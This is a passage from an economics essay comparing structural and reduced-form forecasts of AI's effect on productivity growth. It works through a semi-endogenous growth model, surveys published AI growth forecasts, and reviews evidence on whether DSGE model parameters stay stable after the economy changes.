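Take λ = 1, β = 2 and n = 4 percent. If productivity is growing by 1 percent a year, the right-hand side is 4 − 2 = 2 percent, so growth speeds up. If productivity is growing by 3 percent, it is 4 − 6 = −2 percent, so growth slows down. Growth settles at 2 percent, where the two terms cancel. In general,

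steady growth = λn/β

Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model. Research inside the model produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on n, which ultimately comes from population growth. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) shows that in a related model, growth can overshoot and cycle instead of settling down if existing knowledge hinders new discoveries strongly enough.

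The fitted trend is a reduced form of this model, so it holds only while n is steady.

Even without AI, n may not stay steady. Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only 0.3 percentage points of the 2 percent annual growth in US income per person since the 1950s, and a rising share of people doing research accounts for about 0.7. The rest comes from more schooling, more people in work and a better allocation of talent. Neither the research share nor these other factors can increase forever, so with his parameters growth would eventually fall to 0.3 percent a year.

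Jones also finds that growth in US research employment slowed from 3.4 percent a year in 1981–2003 to 2.1 percent in 2003–2018. The same proportional slowdown in the example would lower n from 4 percent to about 2.5 percent and steady growth from 2 percent to about 1.2 percent.

### Ten years of faster research growth

Now suppose that machines take over research and n rises overnight from 4 to 40 percent. This could happen, for example, if more efficient AI let the same chips do the work of more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares such gains to population growth for AI labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers an even faster scenario, in which the number of researchers grows by about 90 percent a year.

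The new steady growth rate is 1 × 40/2 = 20 percent. Productivity growth doesn't rise to that rate immediately, because research effort on the first day is no larger than it was the day before.

To find the path, write g as (dA/dt)/A and move all the terms in A to the left:

A^(β−1) × dA/dt = θ × S^λ

The left-hand side is the rate at which A^β/β rises, so A^β rises at the rate βθS^λ. We can choose units in which A and S both start at 1. Growth starts at 2 percent, so θ is 0.02. After t years of 40 percent growth, research effort is e^(0.4t), where e is about 2.718. With β = 2, A² therefore rises at the rate 2 × 0.02 × e^(0.4t). Adding this up from the start to year t gives

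A² = 1 + 0.1 × (e^(0.4t) − 1)

The 0.1 is 0.04/0.4, which is also the old steady growth rate divided by the new one. The research equation then gives the growth rate in any year as 0.02 × S/A².

| | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort, S | e² = 7.389 | e⁴ = 54.598 |
| A² | 1 + 0.1 × 6.389 = 1.639 | 1 + 0.1 × 53.598 = 6.360 |
| Productivity, A | 1.28 | 2.52 |
| Growth rate, 0.02 × S/A² | 9.0% | 17.2% |
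| Productivity on the old trend | e^0.1 = 1.11 | e^0.2 = 1.22 |

As a check, putting the old n of 4 percent through the same steps gives A² = e^(0.04t), so A = e^(0.02t), which is the old trend.

These growth rates compound continuously, which makes little difference at 2 percent but a large one at 40 percent. Effort that grows continuously at 40 percent is 49 percent higher after a year. If it were only 40 percent higher each year, it would rise 29-fold in ten years instead of 55-fold, and productivity would reach 2.06 instead of 2.52.

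The effect also depends on whether automation makes the research workforce larger or makes it grow faster. Suppose machines raise research effort tenfold overnight, and it then grows by 4 percent a year as before. Productivity growth jumps to 20 percent and then fades. After ten years productivity is 2.43 times its starting level, almost as high as in the main example, but growth is down to 5 percent and still falling towards 2 percent. Productivity ends up about 3.2 times as high as on the old trend and grows at the old rate.

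### What changed and what the model assumes did not

The model has one equation for how research effort grows and another for how effort raises productivity. Automation replaced only the effort equation. The productivity equation kept the same θ, λ and β, so a unit of machine research produces as many ideas as a unit of human research, and ideas keep getting harder to find at the same rate as before.

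That assumption could fail. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that research also needs capital, so each further increase in AI thinking would help less. Weak links would also delay the gains, and λ might change once machines do the work. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the same research equation and find that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human workers. They caution against high confidence because this prediction extends the models beyond the conditions in which economists have seen them work.

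The new equation for effort also needs justification, since the example simply assumes that effort grows by 40 percent a year. Jones works out a different version, in which the economy spends a constant share of its output on research machines. If machines do all the research but people still produce the goods, research effort grows as fast as output, at n + g, where n is now population growth. With λ = 1, β = 2 and population growth of 4 percent a year, long-run growth satisfies 4 + g = 2g, so g is 4 percent. This is a fifth of the 20 percent in the main example, even though the research equation is the same.

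The fitted trend cannot show any of this, because its only variable is time. The change is also hard to detect early in productivity data. When n changes, productivity is exactly on the trend and growing by 2 percent. A year later it is only 0.4 percent above the trend, too little to notice among ordinary economic fluctuations.

Suppose a forecaster sees this problem and fits productivity to research effort instead of time. In the old data, productivity rises by 0.5 percent for every 1 percent rise in effort, so it is proportional to the square root of effort. When effort rises 54.6-fold, this relationship predicts that productivity will rise 7.39-fold, nearly three times the model's figure.

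The error comes from fitting the relationship to a period of steady growth. Productivity depends on all the research done so far, and when effort grows by 4 percent a year, much of that research is decades old. After ten years of 40 percent growth, most of it is recent, so there is less accumulated research for a given level of current effort. The forecast stays about three times too high however long the new growth rate lasts.

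### Different parameters, same past

The old data also don't determine λ and β separately. Steady growth depends on them only through their ratio, so λ = 0.3 and β = 0.6 give 0.3 × 4/0.6 = 2 percent, the same as before. Both pairs imply the same steady growth path, so no amount of data from that period can distinguish them.

With n at 40 percent, both pairs also lead eventually to the same 20 percent growth, but they get there at different speeds. For λ = 0.3 and β = 0.6, the earlier steps give

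A^0.6 = 1 + 0.1 × (e^(0.12t) − 1)

After ten years, e^1.2 is 3.320, so A^0.6 is 1.232. Raising this to the power 1/0.6 gives productivity of 1.42.

| Years after the change | Old trend | Productivity, λ = 1 and β = 2 | Productivity, λ = 0.3 and β = 0.6 | Growth, λ = 1 and β = 2 | Growth, λ = 0.3 and β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.14 | 9.0% | 3.4% |
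| 10 | 1.22 | 2.52 | 1.42 | 17.2% | 5.4% |
| 20 | 1.49 | 17.29 | 3.18 | 19.9% | 11.0% |

When λ is 0.3, a large increase in effort raises growth only a little at first. Jones derives a formula for how long growth takes to get halfway to its new steady rate. Here it gives 6 years if λ is 1 and 20 years if λ is 0.3. Because of this delay, productivity stays about 15 times as high with a λ of 1 as with a λ of 0.3, even after both versions are growing by 20 percent a year.

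Other pairs of λ and β fit the past equally well, as long as β is twice λ. As λ falls towards zero, the ten-year forecast falls towards 1.22, the old trend. If λ is at most 1, the forecast can therefore be anything from just above the old trend to 2.52. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* conservatively estimates that 100 times as much research effort over a year gives about a 30-fold speed-up. That implies a λ of about 0.74 in this equation, and productivity of 2.02 after ten years.

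Real data are less regular than the example, but still too regular to estimate λ and β separately with much precision. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, study annual US figures on productivity and research from 1948 to 2014. The two series rise together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that the 67 years provide only about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. They estimate λ at 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8, and β at 5.42, with a standard error of about 2.5.

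Erdil and colleagues estimate the ratio λ/β much more precisely, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, but only by assuming that λ is above zero. The data do not clearly rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that more research does not raise growth at all. They conclude that anyone who believes research has driven US productivity growth needs reasons from outside these data.

The example's ratio of 0.5 is also higher than the ratio implied by US data. US productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year over the period and research inputs by 5.15 percent, a ratio of 0.27. With that ratio and λ = 1, raising n to 40 percent would multiply productivity by about 1.76 in ten years, compared with 1.15 on the trend.

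Economists often deal with the missing information by assuming a value for λ. Jones sets it to 1 and gets a β of about 3 for the US economy, 0.2 for computer chips and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. In one calculation, Erdil and Besiroglu instead use values from surveys of earlier estimates, which imply that λ and β are both 0.2.

A large change in n would provide the missing evidence. In the example, growth after one year is 2.8 percent if λ is 1 and 2.2 percent if λ is 0.3. That difference is much smaller than the usual variation in annual US growth, which is about 2 points. After five years the gap is 5.6 points, which would be easy to detect, but half of the ten-year forecast period would be over by then.

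## How much mechanism the published AI growth forecasts contain

Most published forecasts of AI's effect on growth combine structural and reduced-form methods. They contain equations for how AI affects the economy, constants estimated on data from before advanced AI, and numbers that the forecaster assumes, usually for the future path of AI. The results range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to total growth above 30 percent a year, and much of that range comes from differences in the assumed numbers.

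### Four numbers multiplied together

The best-known low forecast takes a single multiplication. In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise TFP over ten years by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the cost it would save on them. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, lists his inputs. Tasks that AI could help with account for 20 percent of GDP, and firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those. The average saving is 27 percent, and it applies only to labour, which accounts for 53.5 percent of the value that these tasks add. The result is

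TFP gain = 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

or 0.66 percent after ten years, which is about 0.07 percentage points a year. The gain in GDP is larger, because firms also add capital. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put Acemoglu's figure for US GDP at under 2 percent over the decade.

The formula rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If a task accounts for 1 percent of all costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.1 percent more from the same inputs. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, point out that the theorem holds for any efficient economy in which doubling all inputs doubles output, so the forecaster does not need to know how firms combine tasks. But it is only a first-order approximation, accurate for small changes.

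An invented example shows why the size of a cost reduction matters. Tasks that make up 30 percent of all costs become cheaper, by 10 percent in one case and by a factor of 100 in the other. For the 10 percent reduction, the rule gives a gain of 30 percent × 10 percent, or 3 percent. The table shows the exact gains for three values of the elasticity of substitution.

| Elasticity between tasks | Output if the tasks become 10 percent cheaper | Output if they become 100 times cheaper |
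|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 times as high | 1.9 times as high |
| 1 | 1.03 times as high | 4 times as high |
| 2 | 1.03 times as high | 31 times as high |

The elasticity of substitution between tasks hardly matters when AI lowers the cost of some tasks slightly, but it determines almost all of the effect on output when the fall in cost is large, because people then change what they spend money on. If the elasticity is below 1, the cheaper tasks become a smaller share of spending, so further savings on them add little to output. If it is above 1, their share grows and each further saving adds more. Hulten's rule leaves out these shifts because it holds spending shares at their initial values.

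Acemoglu assumes that AI takes on less than 5 percent of the economy's tasks and makes them about 14 percent cheaper, a change small enough for the rule to suit his forecast. Anyone who finds the result too low has to dispute these inputs or point to something the formula leaves out. For example, it has no equation for research, so AI cannot speed up discovery in his forecast.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed the inputs. Their forecast, also from 2024, uses the same formula but sets the share of tasks at 60 percent (3 times Acemoglu's value), the share worth automating at 50 percent (2.2 times), the saving at 40 percent (1.5 times) and the labour share at 57 percent (1.07 times). This gives a TFP gain of 6.8 percent over ten years, or about 0.68 points a year. That is ten times Acemoglu's figure because the formula multiplies the inputs, which compounds the moderate differences in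 each.

Both forecasts date from a time when AI mostly meant a chatbot that helped with writing, code or customer service. Acemoglu took his 27 percent saving from early experiments with such tools, and his forecast assumes that AI will save about as much per task in 2034. Adoption has since moved quickly compared with his ten-year total. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of the economy's tasks and that people used it about 10 percent of the time when doing those tasks. They base the first figure on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models and the second on Census Bureau surveys of firms. They also assume savings of 26 to 36 percent. With labour at 60 percent of income, Acemoglu's formula gives a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.38 percent so far.

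The gain so far is roughly 40 to 60 percent of Acemoglu's ten-year forecast, reached in about two years. The savings were measured in field trials and at leading firms, so ordinary users may gain less, and the effect is too small to detect in the productivity statistics. Still, Acemoglu's total now looks too low unless adoption soon stalls. Aghion and Bunel's forecast requires about twenty times the gain so far, which adoption could still produce by 2034.

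### When AI can be added like machines

The high forecasts start from a different mechanism. In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that advanced AI could plausibly push growth in world output above 30 percent a year this century, a pace he called explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu reached a similar conclusion in 2023. Both arguments depend on AI that can replace workers and on the economy's ability to build more of it.

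People are the one input that an economy cannot quickly add. With an exponent of one third on capital, doubling only the machines raises output by about 26 percent, and the next doubling adds the same percentage at twice the cost. If AI can do all the work, firms can double the workers too, and output doubles. Growth then depends on how fast the economy builds:

growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

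Suppose, using invented numbers, that the economy invests 25 percent of its output. Each year, a dollar of machines and AI workers produces 40 cents of output, and 5 percent of this capital wears out. Growth is 0.25 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 5 percent. If better technology raises each dollar's yearly output to 1 dollar, growth rises to 20 percent and stays there. In an economy that needs human workers, the same improvement would speed up growth only until a shortage of those workers slowed it again.

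If machines also do the research, technology keeps improving and growth keeps rising. Potlogea and Ho describe this as the mechanism in Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, where a workforce that can expand quickly lets the economy exploit increasing returns to scale. Automating research would also restore the feedback behind Roodman's accelerating curve.

A mechanism for explosive growth is easy to write down. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, report that an extended version of the model they teach undergraduates gives explosive growth for seemingly innocuous parameters, though they think such growth very unlikely any time soon. The equations are standard, and the constants come from economists' estimates on past data. The result depends on the premise that AI can replace workers, which the models assume rather than derive. They are therefore good evidence about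 what would follow from such AI, but provide almost none about when it will arrive.

### GATE and its $25 trillion

The research organisation Epoch AI tried to bring the arrival of such AI inside the model. *GATE* (2025) connects spending on AI to the tasks AI can do, those tasks to output, and output back to spending. In simplified form, its first two equations are

output = consumption + investment in AI + other investment

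effective compute = number of chips × performance per chip × efficiency of the software

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. A third relationship gives the share of tasks AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available for them, based on the effective compute that developers use to train and run AI. People do the remaining tasks. The extra output pays for more chips and more research into hardware and software.

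GATE models a planner who divides each year's output between consumption and the two kinds of investment. The planner chooses the path that gives households the highest value of consumption over time, counting future consumption for less than present consumption. This meets one of Lucas's demands, because investment responds to the expected future instead of following a fitted equation. In the default version, however, the planner knows exactly how AI will develop, which is far more foresight than any real investor has.

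In the default simulations, Potlogea and Ho find that growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Reaching 30 percent growth requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They had expected the remaining human tasks to hold growth back more.

A rough calculation shows why they do not. GATE's default setting corresponds to an elasticity between tasks of about 0.61, so the tasks are weak links. If digital workers become unlimited in 30 percent of tasks and people move to the other 70 percent, each remaining task gets 43 percent more people. The economy's combined labour input then rises about 2.5-fold, or 20 percent a year if spread over five years. If the displaced people could not move, it would rise only about 1.7-fold. Either way, the gain comes once, so growth stays high only if AI keeps taking over more tasks.

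Potlogea and Ho tested whether three obstacles would return growth to normal: investors were unsure how much AI could automate, AI companies captured only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers could not switch tasks. With all three, growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

But the default version gives growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The default version also implies that the best level of investment in AI in 2025 would have been $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. The Stargate project, one of the largest AI commitments at the time, was $500 billion. Accounting for two of the obstacles, investors' uncertainty and their inability to capture all the value AI creates, lowers the best level of investment only to about 15 percent of world output.

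Potlogea and Ho take this partly as evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. Model error seems more likely to explain most of the gap, since a fiftyfold difference is hard to explain by caution alone. GATE leaves out the time firms need to adopt AI and the robots that manual work requires. Including either would lower the return on early investment. It also leaves out productivity growth that does not come from AI, and including that would raise its forecasts.

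GATE has more mechanism than any other forecast here, but it still requires an estimate of how much computing power full automation would take. Economists cannot estimate this from past data because no economy has been fully automated. GATE uses a value based on the limited evidence available and expert opinion, and users can enter their own.

### Weak links measured on past automation

Jones and Tonetti instead rely as much as they can on historical data. Their model also lets machines do research, yet in their slower simulation average income in 2060 is only 13 percent above the old trend, or about a third of a percentage point of extra growth a year.

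In Jones and Tonetti's model, people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Research produces ideas, which improve machines much faster than they improve people. As machines improve, they take over more tasks and output rises. A fixed share of that output pays for more research, which repeats the cycle they call a flywheel. The cycle is slow because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, so the tasks people still do limit how fast output can grow.

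They illustrate the drag with an extreme case in which software, which accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, becomes infinitely productive. GDP would rise by less than 1 percent with an elasticity of 0.3, and by about 2 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. If machines became infinitely productive at cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP, output would rise by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3, by half with 0.5, and more than threefold with 0.75.

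These figures are calculated with everything else held fixed, so the people who used to do the cognitive work do not move to the remaining tasks. Moving them would raise the figures a good deal, as it does in GATE. Even so, the elasticity accounts for much of the difference between the two models. With an elasticity of 0.3, the rough calculation for GATE gives about a 1.7-fold increase in labour input instead of a 2.5-fold one.

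How fast the drag fades depends on how much harder each task is to automate than the last. Jones and Tonetti represent this with a curve that ranks tasks by how good machines are at them compared with people. They chose the two numbers that shape the curve to match capital's share of income in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023, given their estimates of how many tasks machines did in those years. The simulations then follow the same curve through the tasks that machines have yet to take over, so the model still relies on a fitted trend, but in the difficulty of automation instead of in income.

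Other numbers also come from past data. Across private business, machines improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, and in the computer industry the difference was 9.5 points. The exponents in the research equation come from earlier studies of human researchers. Jones and Tonetti relied on what they call introspection for one number, the 0.5 percent a year by which people improve at their tasks. They also had to assume what happens to the last few tasks, because no past data could show it.

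The faster simulation applies the computer industry's 9.5 points to the whole economy. Growth per person starts at 4.2 percent a year and passes 6 percent by 2030. Actual growth per person is now far below 4.2 percent, so this simulation is best read as showing what would happen if every machine improved as fast as computers have.

Coey objects to a simplification in the model's mechanism, which has each new idea improve machines across all tasks at once. Real companies have strong reasons to aim their research at the tasks that hold output back. If they succeeded, machines would improve at those tasks sooner than the historical curve implies. The model cannot represent this effect, and the past data used to set its curve would not show how large it might be.

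### Three scenarios from Anthropic

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute published scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, which range from less than half a percentage point of extra growth to growth of 15 percent a year by 2030. Jones co-wrote both this model and the one with Tonetti, but this one takes the future of AI as an input. Korinek and colleagues say the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them.

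The core of the model is Acemoglu's formula, in which the rise in TFP is approximately labour's share of income (0.6) times the share of tasks that AI affects, times how often people use AI for those tasks, times the saving when they do. The table gives the last three inputs and the results for the start of 2030.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
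| How often people use it for them | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving when they do | 26–36% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP, above the path without AI | | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP, above the path without AI | | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The mid-2026 column relies mostly on measurements. The inputs for 2030 are assumptions, although the range for affected tasks is based on published ratings of what language models could feasibly do. Between the two dates, the share of tasks and the rate of use follow S-shaped adoption curves.

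The product of the three inputs rises almost fortyfold in three and a half years in the extreme scenario and roughly triples in the modest one. This difference is an input to the model, and it explains most of the gap in growth between them. If the curves reached their limit, AI would do all cognitive work, and growth from this source would then depend only on how fast the savings rose. The model stops in 2030, so it is not evidence that growth of 15 percent would last.

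The equations are still useful for calculating how AI affects GDP. The savings in the extreme scenario are too large for Hulten's rule, so Korinek and colleagues solve the model exactly with an elasticity of 0.5. The exact solution lowers the estimated TFP gain from AI use by about a tenth. GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP because firms install 56 percent more capital.

The GDP gain in the extreme scenario depends on how readily savers and foreign investors supply capital. Korinek and colleagues set this responsiveness to half of an earlier estimate by Benjamin Moll and two co-authors, which puts GDP 32 percent above the path without AI. If the responsiveness were a third of the value they chose, the gain would be 21 percent. If capital were unlimited at today's rate of return, it would be 43 percent.

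The model also includes people who lose cognitive jobs and look for work elsewhere, using US data on how often job-seekers change occupation. In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive jobs end up 11.5 percent lower than without AI, and wages in other jobs end up 34 percent higher. Many displaced workers produce nothing while they search, which lowers GDP.

Faster research adds almost nothing. The model has a research equation like the one in the worked example, but research spending stays at the same share of GDP as it would without AI, so research can expand only as fast as the economy. In the extreme scenario, research is about a third larger by 2030 than it would be without AI, whereas research effort in the worked example rose 55-fold in ten years. A third more research would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but by 2030 it has added only 0.6 percent.

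Korinek and colleagues call these effects a likely lower bound, because the model has no feedback from research to AI itself. They say any gains from AI that improves AI are "hard-coded" into the assumed savings. Anthropic's introduction to the scenarios, *What will our economic future look like?*, describes the extreme scenario as likely to require such self-improvement. The model therefore assumes the most disputed step towards 15 percent growth.

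The scenarios come from Anthropic, which sells the technology. Korinek is the company's head of transformative AI economic studies, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), and its economics team built the model. The team used Claude as a research and writing assistant and based one of the starting points on data about Claude's use. A reader might suspect the company of favouring large effects, though the extreme scenario, with nearly one in eight workers unemployed, does little to promote its product.

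Anthropic asked outside economists, including Acemoglu, Moll and Tonetti, for comments but not for their endorsement. Some thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. Because Korinek and colleagues list every input with its source, a sceptical reader can replace the 2030 values and solve the model again.

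To run the model on the public's expectations, they surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 about what AI will be able to do by 2030, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save. They ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question they needed. The median result was GDP growth of 5.3 percent in the year to 2030, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results ranged from 3 to 10 percent. The equations were the same for every respondent, so the differences in growth came from their different views about AI.

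### The case against double-digit growth

Moll, whose estimate of capital supply Korinek and colleagues halved, published his own view with Alex Imas the same month. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, and cite OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics as a sign that this has begun. But they consider economic growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline.

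They advise people to think about the level of income before the growth rate. An economy that grows by 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years. At 16.6 percent a year, it would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. This is a helpful check on intuition, though it does not rule out a tenfold rise. Their own baseline of 4.7 percent is also optimistic. At that rate, the economy would be almost 50 percent larger after 15 years than at 2 percent, a far bigger gain than the 13 percent by 2060 in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation. The rate is also well above the 3.5 percent that the median economist in the Chicago Fed survey expected for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress.

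Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five things to happen together:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the goods and services that AI has automated, instead of shifting their money to things that still need human labour or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
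- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

An outcome that requires several conditions can be improbable even when each condition is fairly likely. If the five conditions were independent and each had a 55 percent chance, all five would hold only 5 percent of the time. They are not independent, however, because AI that could automate research would probably automate other work quickly too, and rapid growth in some industries would create buyers for the output of others.

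The fifth condition may not be necessary. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth passes 15 percent while the stock of ideas grows by only 2 percent a year. Cheaper cognitive work and more capital are enough, provided AI's abilities and use rise as fast as the scenario assumes. Moll and Imas can reply that nobody should expect such a path without automated research. Their strongest point is then the first condition, on the speed of adoption, because the scenarios assume that speed and economists can check it each year.

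The baseline of 4 to 5 percent does not come from a solved model, and Moll and Imas say they are not making a forecast. They have nevertheless bet money that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. Growth of 12 percent would contradict their view but would not lose them the bet. In the extreme scenario, growth passes 15 percent in the year to January 2030.

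### The forecasts side by side

The table shows what each forecaster took from past data and what they had to assume. Only the constants of a production function or a labour market come mainly from past data. In nearly every row, the forecaster assumes or extrapolates how today's AI will develop into future AI, however detailed the equations that follow.

| Forecast | Main mechanism | From past data | Assumed or extrapolated | Result |
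|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | Share of tasks × cost saved | Labour share, savings in early trials | Adoption over ten years | 0.07 points of extra TFP growth a year |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | The same | Labour share | More tasks, wider adoption, larger savings | 0.68 points of extra TFP growth a year |
| Davidson (2021), Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) | The economy can build AI workers as it builds machines | Returns to human research | AI can replace workers | Growth above 30% a year is plausible |
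| *GATE* (2025) | Investment buys computing power, which automates tasks | Some default parameters | Computing power needed for full automation, investors' foresight | Above 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks |
| Jones and Tonetti (2026) | Ideas improve machines, and human tasks hold output back | Automation and capital's share since 1950 | Difficulty of the remaining tasks | 2.5% a year by 2075, or above 6% by 2030 if all machines improve as fast as computers |
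| Korinek and colleagues (2026) | Share of tasks × cost saved, plus capital and job search | US labour market, AI use up to 2026 | AI's abilities, use and savings in 2030 | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year by 2030 |
| Moll and Imas (2026) | Five conditions, without a solved model | Current growth of about 2% | How likely the conditions are | 4–5% a year as a baseline, above 10% extremely unlikely within 10–15 years |

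## How structural models have fared when the economy changed

Nearly every forecaster in the table above took some numbers from the economy before advanced AI and assumed they would stay the same. Economists have examined this kind of assumption most closely in models of recessions and inflation. The standard ones are dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which derive output, prices and employment from the decisions of households and firms. Many central banks use them, and economists developed them partly to withstand the policy changes that Lucas had warned about.

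A structural model can fail after the economy changes because one of its constants moves, because an equation for the whole economy hides a change in who works or which firms produce, or because the model lacks a mechanism that starts to matter. These errors are hard to tell apart in the data, because a model that lacks a mechanism can often fit the new figures only if its constants are changed.

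### Constants that move

Most DSGE models assume that firms change their prices only now and then. In the usual version, which Guillermo Calvo proposed in 1983, every firm has the same fixed chance of changing its price each quarter. If 75 percent of firms keep their price in a quarter, the average price lasts 1/(1 − 0.75), or four quarters. The longer prices last, the more a cut in interest rates raises output instead of inflation, so a central bank that relies on such a model needs an accurate estimate of how long they last.

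There is little reason to expect the frequency of price changes to be constant. A firm that leaves its price alone for a year loses little when inflation is 2 percent, but a good deal when it is 10 percent. In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2007) estimated a DSGE model on 184 quarters of US data and let this frequency vary over time. In their estimates, prices lasted a long time in the late 1950s, much less in the inflationary years that followed, and longer again once inflation came down. They suspect that firms choose when to change their prices, which would make the frequency a result of inflation and policy rather than a deep parameter.

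Similar doubts apply to technology. Most models fix the exponent on capital in the production function. But if labour becomes expensive relative to machines, inventors have a reason to look for methods that use more machines, which may change the exponent.

They let only one parameter drift at a time, which they acknowledge is a weakness in their evidence. Cogley (2008), in *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, explains how this can mislead. Suppose the Federal Reserve became tougher on inflation around 1980, so that bursts of inflation faded faster. If an economist holds the Fed's policy rule fixed and lets only a pricing parameter drift, the estimate of that parameter will change to account for the faster fading, even if firms set prices exactly as before.

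Cogley and Argia Sbordone had earlier kept the pricing parameters constant and let the long-run rate of inflation drift instead. Their model's inflation forecasts had a correlation of 0.979 with those of a statistical model fitted freely to the data. It also implied that a typical price lasts 4.1 months, close to the 4.4 months that other economists had found in records of individual prices. Letting the pricing parameters vary did not improve the fit. The drift that Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez found may therefore come from something their model held fixed.

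*Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"* (Schorfheide, 2008) estimated a model separately on three periods, holding its parameters constant within each. The share of firms that could not reset their price in a given quarter was 0.78 in 1955–69, 0.57 in 1970–79 and 0.79 in 1987–2004, so the average price lasted about 4.5, 2.3 and 4.8 quarters respectively. Yet the three versions of the model gave similar estimates of how much an interest rate cut would raise output and inflation. Other parameters had also shifted, and the shifts may have offset one another. The agreement is not strong evidence, because the 1970s sample has only 39 quarters and the range of plausible effects is wide.

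Schorfheide also used a simple model to infer how willing Americans were to work between 1949 and 2003 from their hours, wages, consumption and tax rates. This willingness, supposedly a matter of taste, tended to rise after the tax rate on labour income did. A model that treated it as fixed would have predicted too large a fall in hours after a tax increase.

Canova, Ferroni and Matthes point out in *Detecting and Analyzing the Effects of Time-Varying Parameters in DSGE Models* that a model can be structural even if its parameters vary. For example, households may become more or less patient as they grow wealthier. If the link between wealth and patience is stable, a modeller can add it to the model as another equation.

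In a simulated economy where patience and the rate at which machines wear out drift for unrelated reasons, people respond to better technology almost exactly as they would if both were constant. When both depend on how much capital the economy has, people respond by consuming more and working and saving less. Drift in a parameter therefore matters most to a forecaster when the change under study also affects that parameter.

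Cogley adds that Lucas never said DSGE models were structural. Given enough data, a model with the right equations will produce the same estimates of preferences and technology before and after a policy change. If the equations are wrong, the estimates will converge on whichever values fit each period best, which need not be the same.

### One household standing in for millions

DSGE models often replace all households with a single representative one, which is convenient but hides changes in who is working. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 workers produce 3 units an hour each and another 10 produce 1 unit each, for a total of 160. If the government then offers more generous benefits and 5 of the less productive workers leave, employment falls by 8.3 percent but output by only 3.1 percent. Output per worker rises by 5.7 percent, although nobody has become more productive. An economist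 who saw only the totals might conclude that technology had improved.

Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2010), in *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique*, measured how large this problem can be. They simulated an economy in which households differ in productivity and savings, cannot fully insure against losing income, and work either a full shift or not at all. They designed it to resemble the United States, including its spread of earnings and much of its spread of wealth. Then they fitted a one-household model to 200 quarters of the simulated totals, as an economist would with 50 years of real data.

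The one-household model fitted well and, by the usual statistical standard, did better than a more flexible model with no economic theory in it, so its fit gave no sign of trouble. But it fitted well partly because it attributed otherwise unexplained movements in hours worked to shifts in the household's tastes, which never changed in the simulated economy.

Chang and colleagues then changed fiscal policy and estimated the model again. The estimates of the household's responsiveness to wages, its patience and the average level of productivity all changed with the policy. To see how this affects a forecast, they raised transfers to households from 36 to 50 percent of government spending and compared the true long-run effects with the model's predictions from its old parameters.

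| Long-run effect of higher transfers | One-household model, 90 percent range | Simulated economy |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −3.04 to −3.22% | −5.25% |
| Output | −3.04 to −3.22% | −2.17% |
| Consumption | +1.79 to +1.98% | +3.09% |
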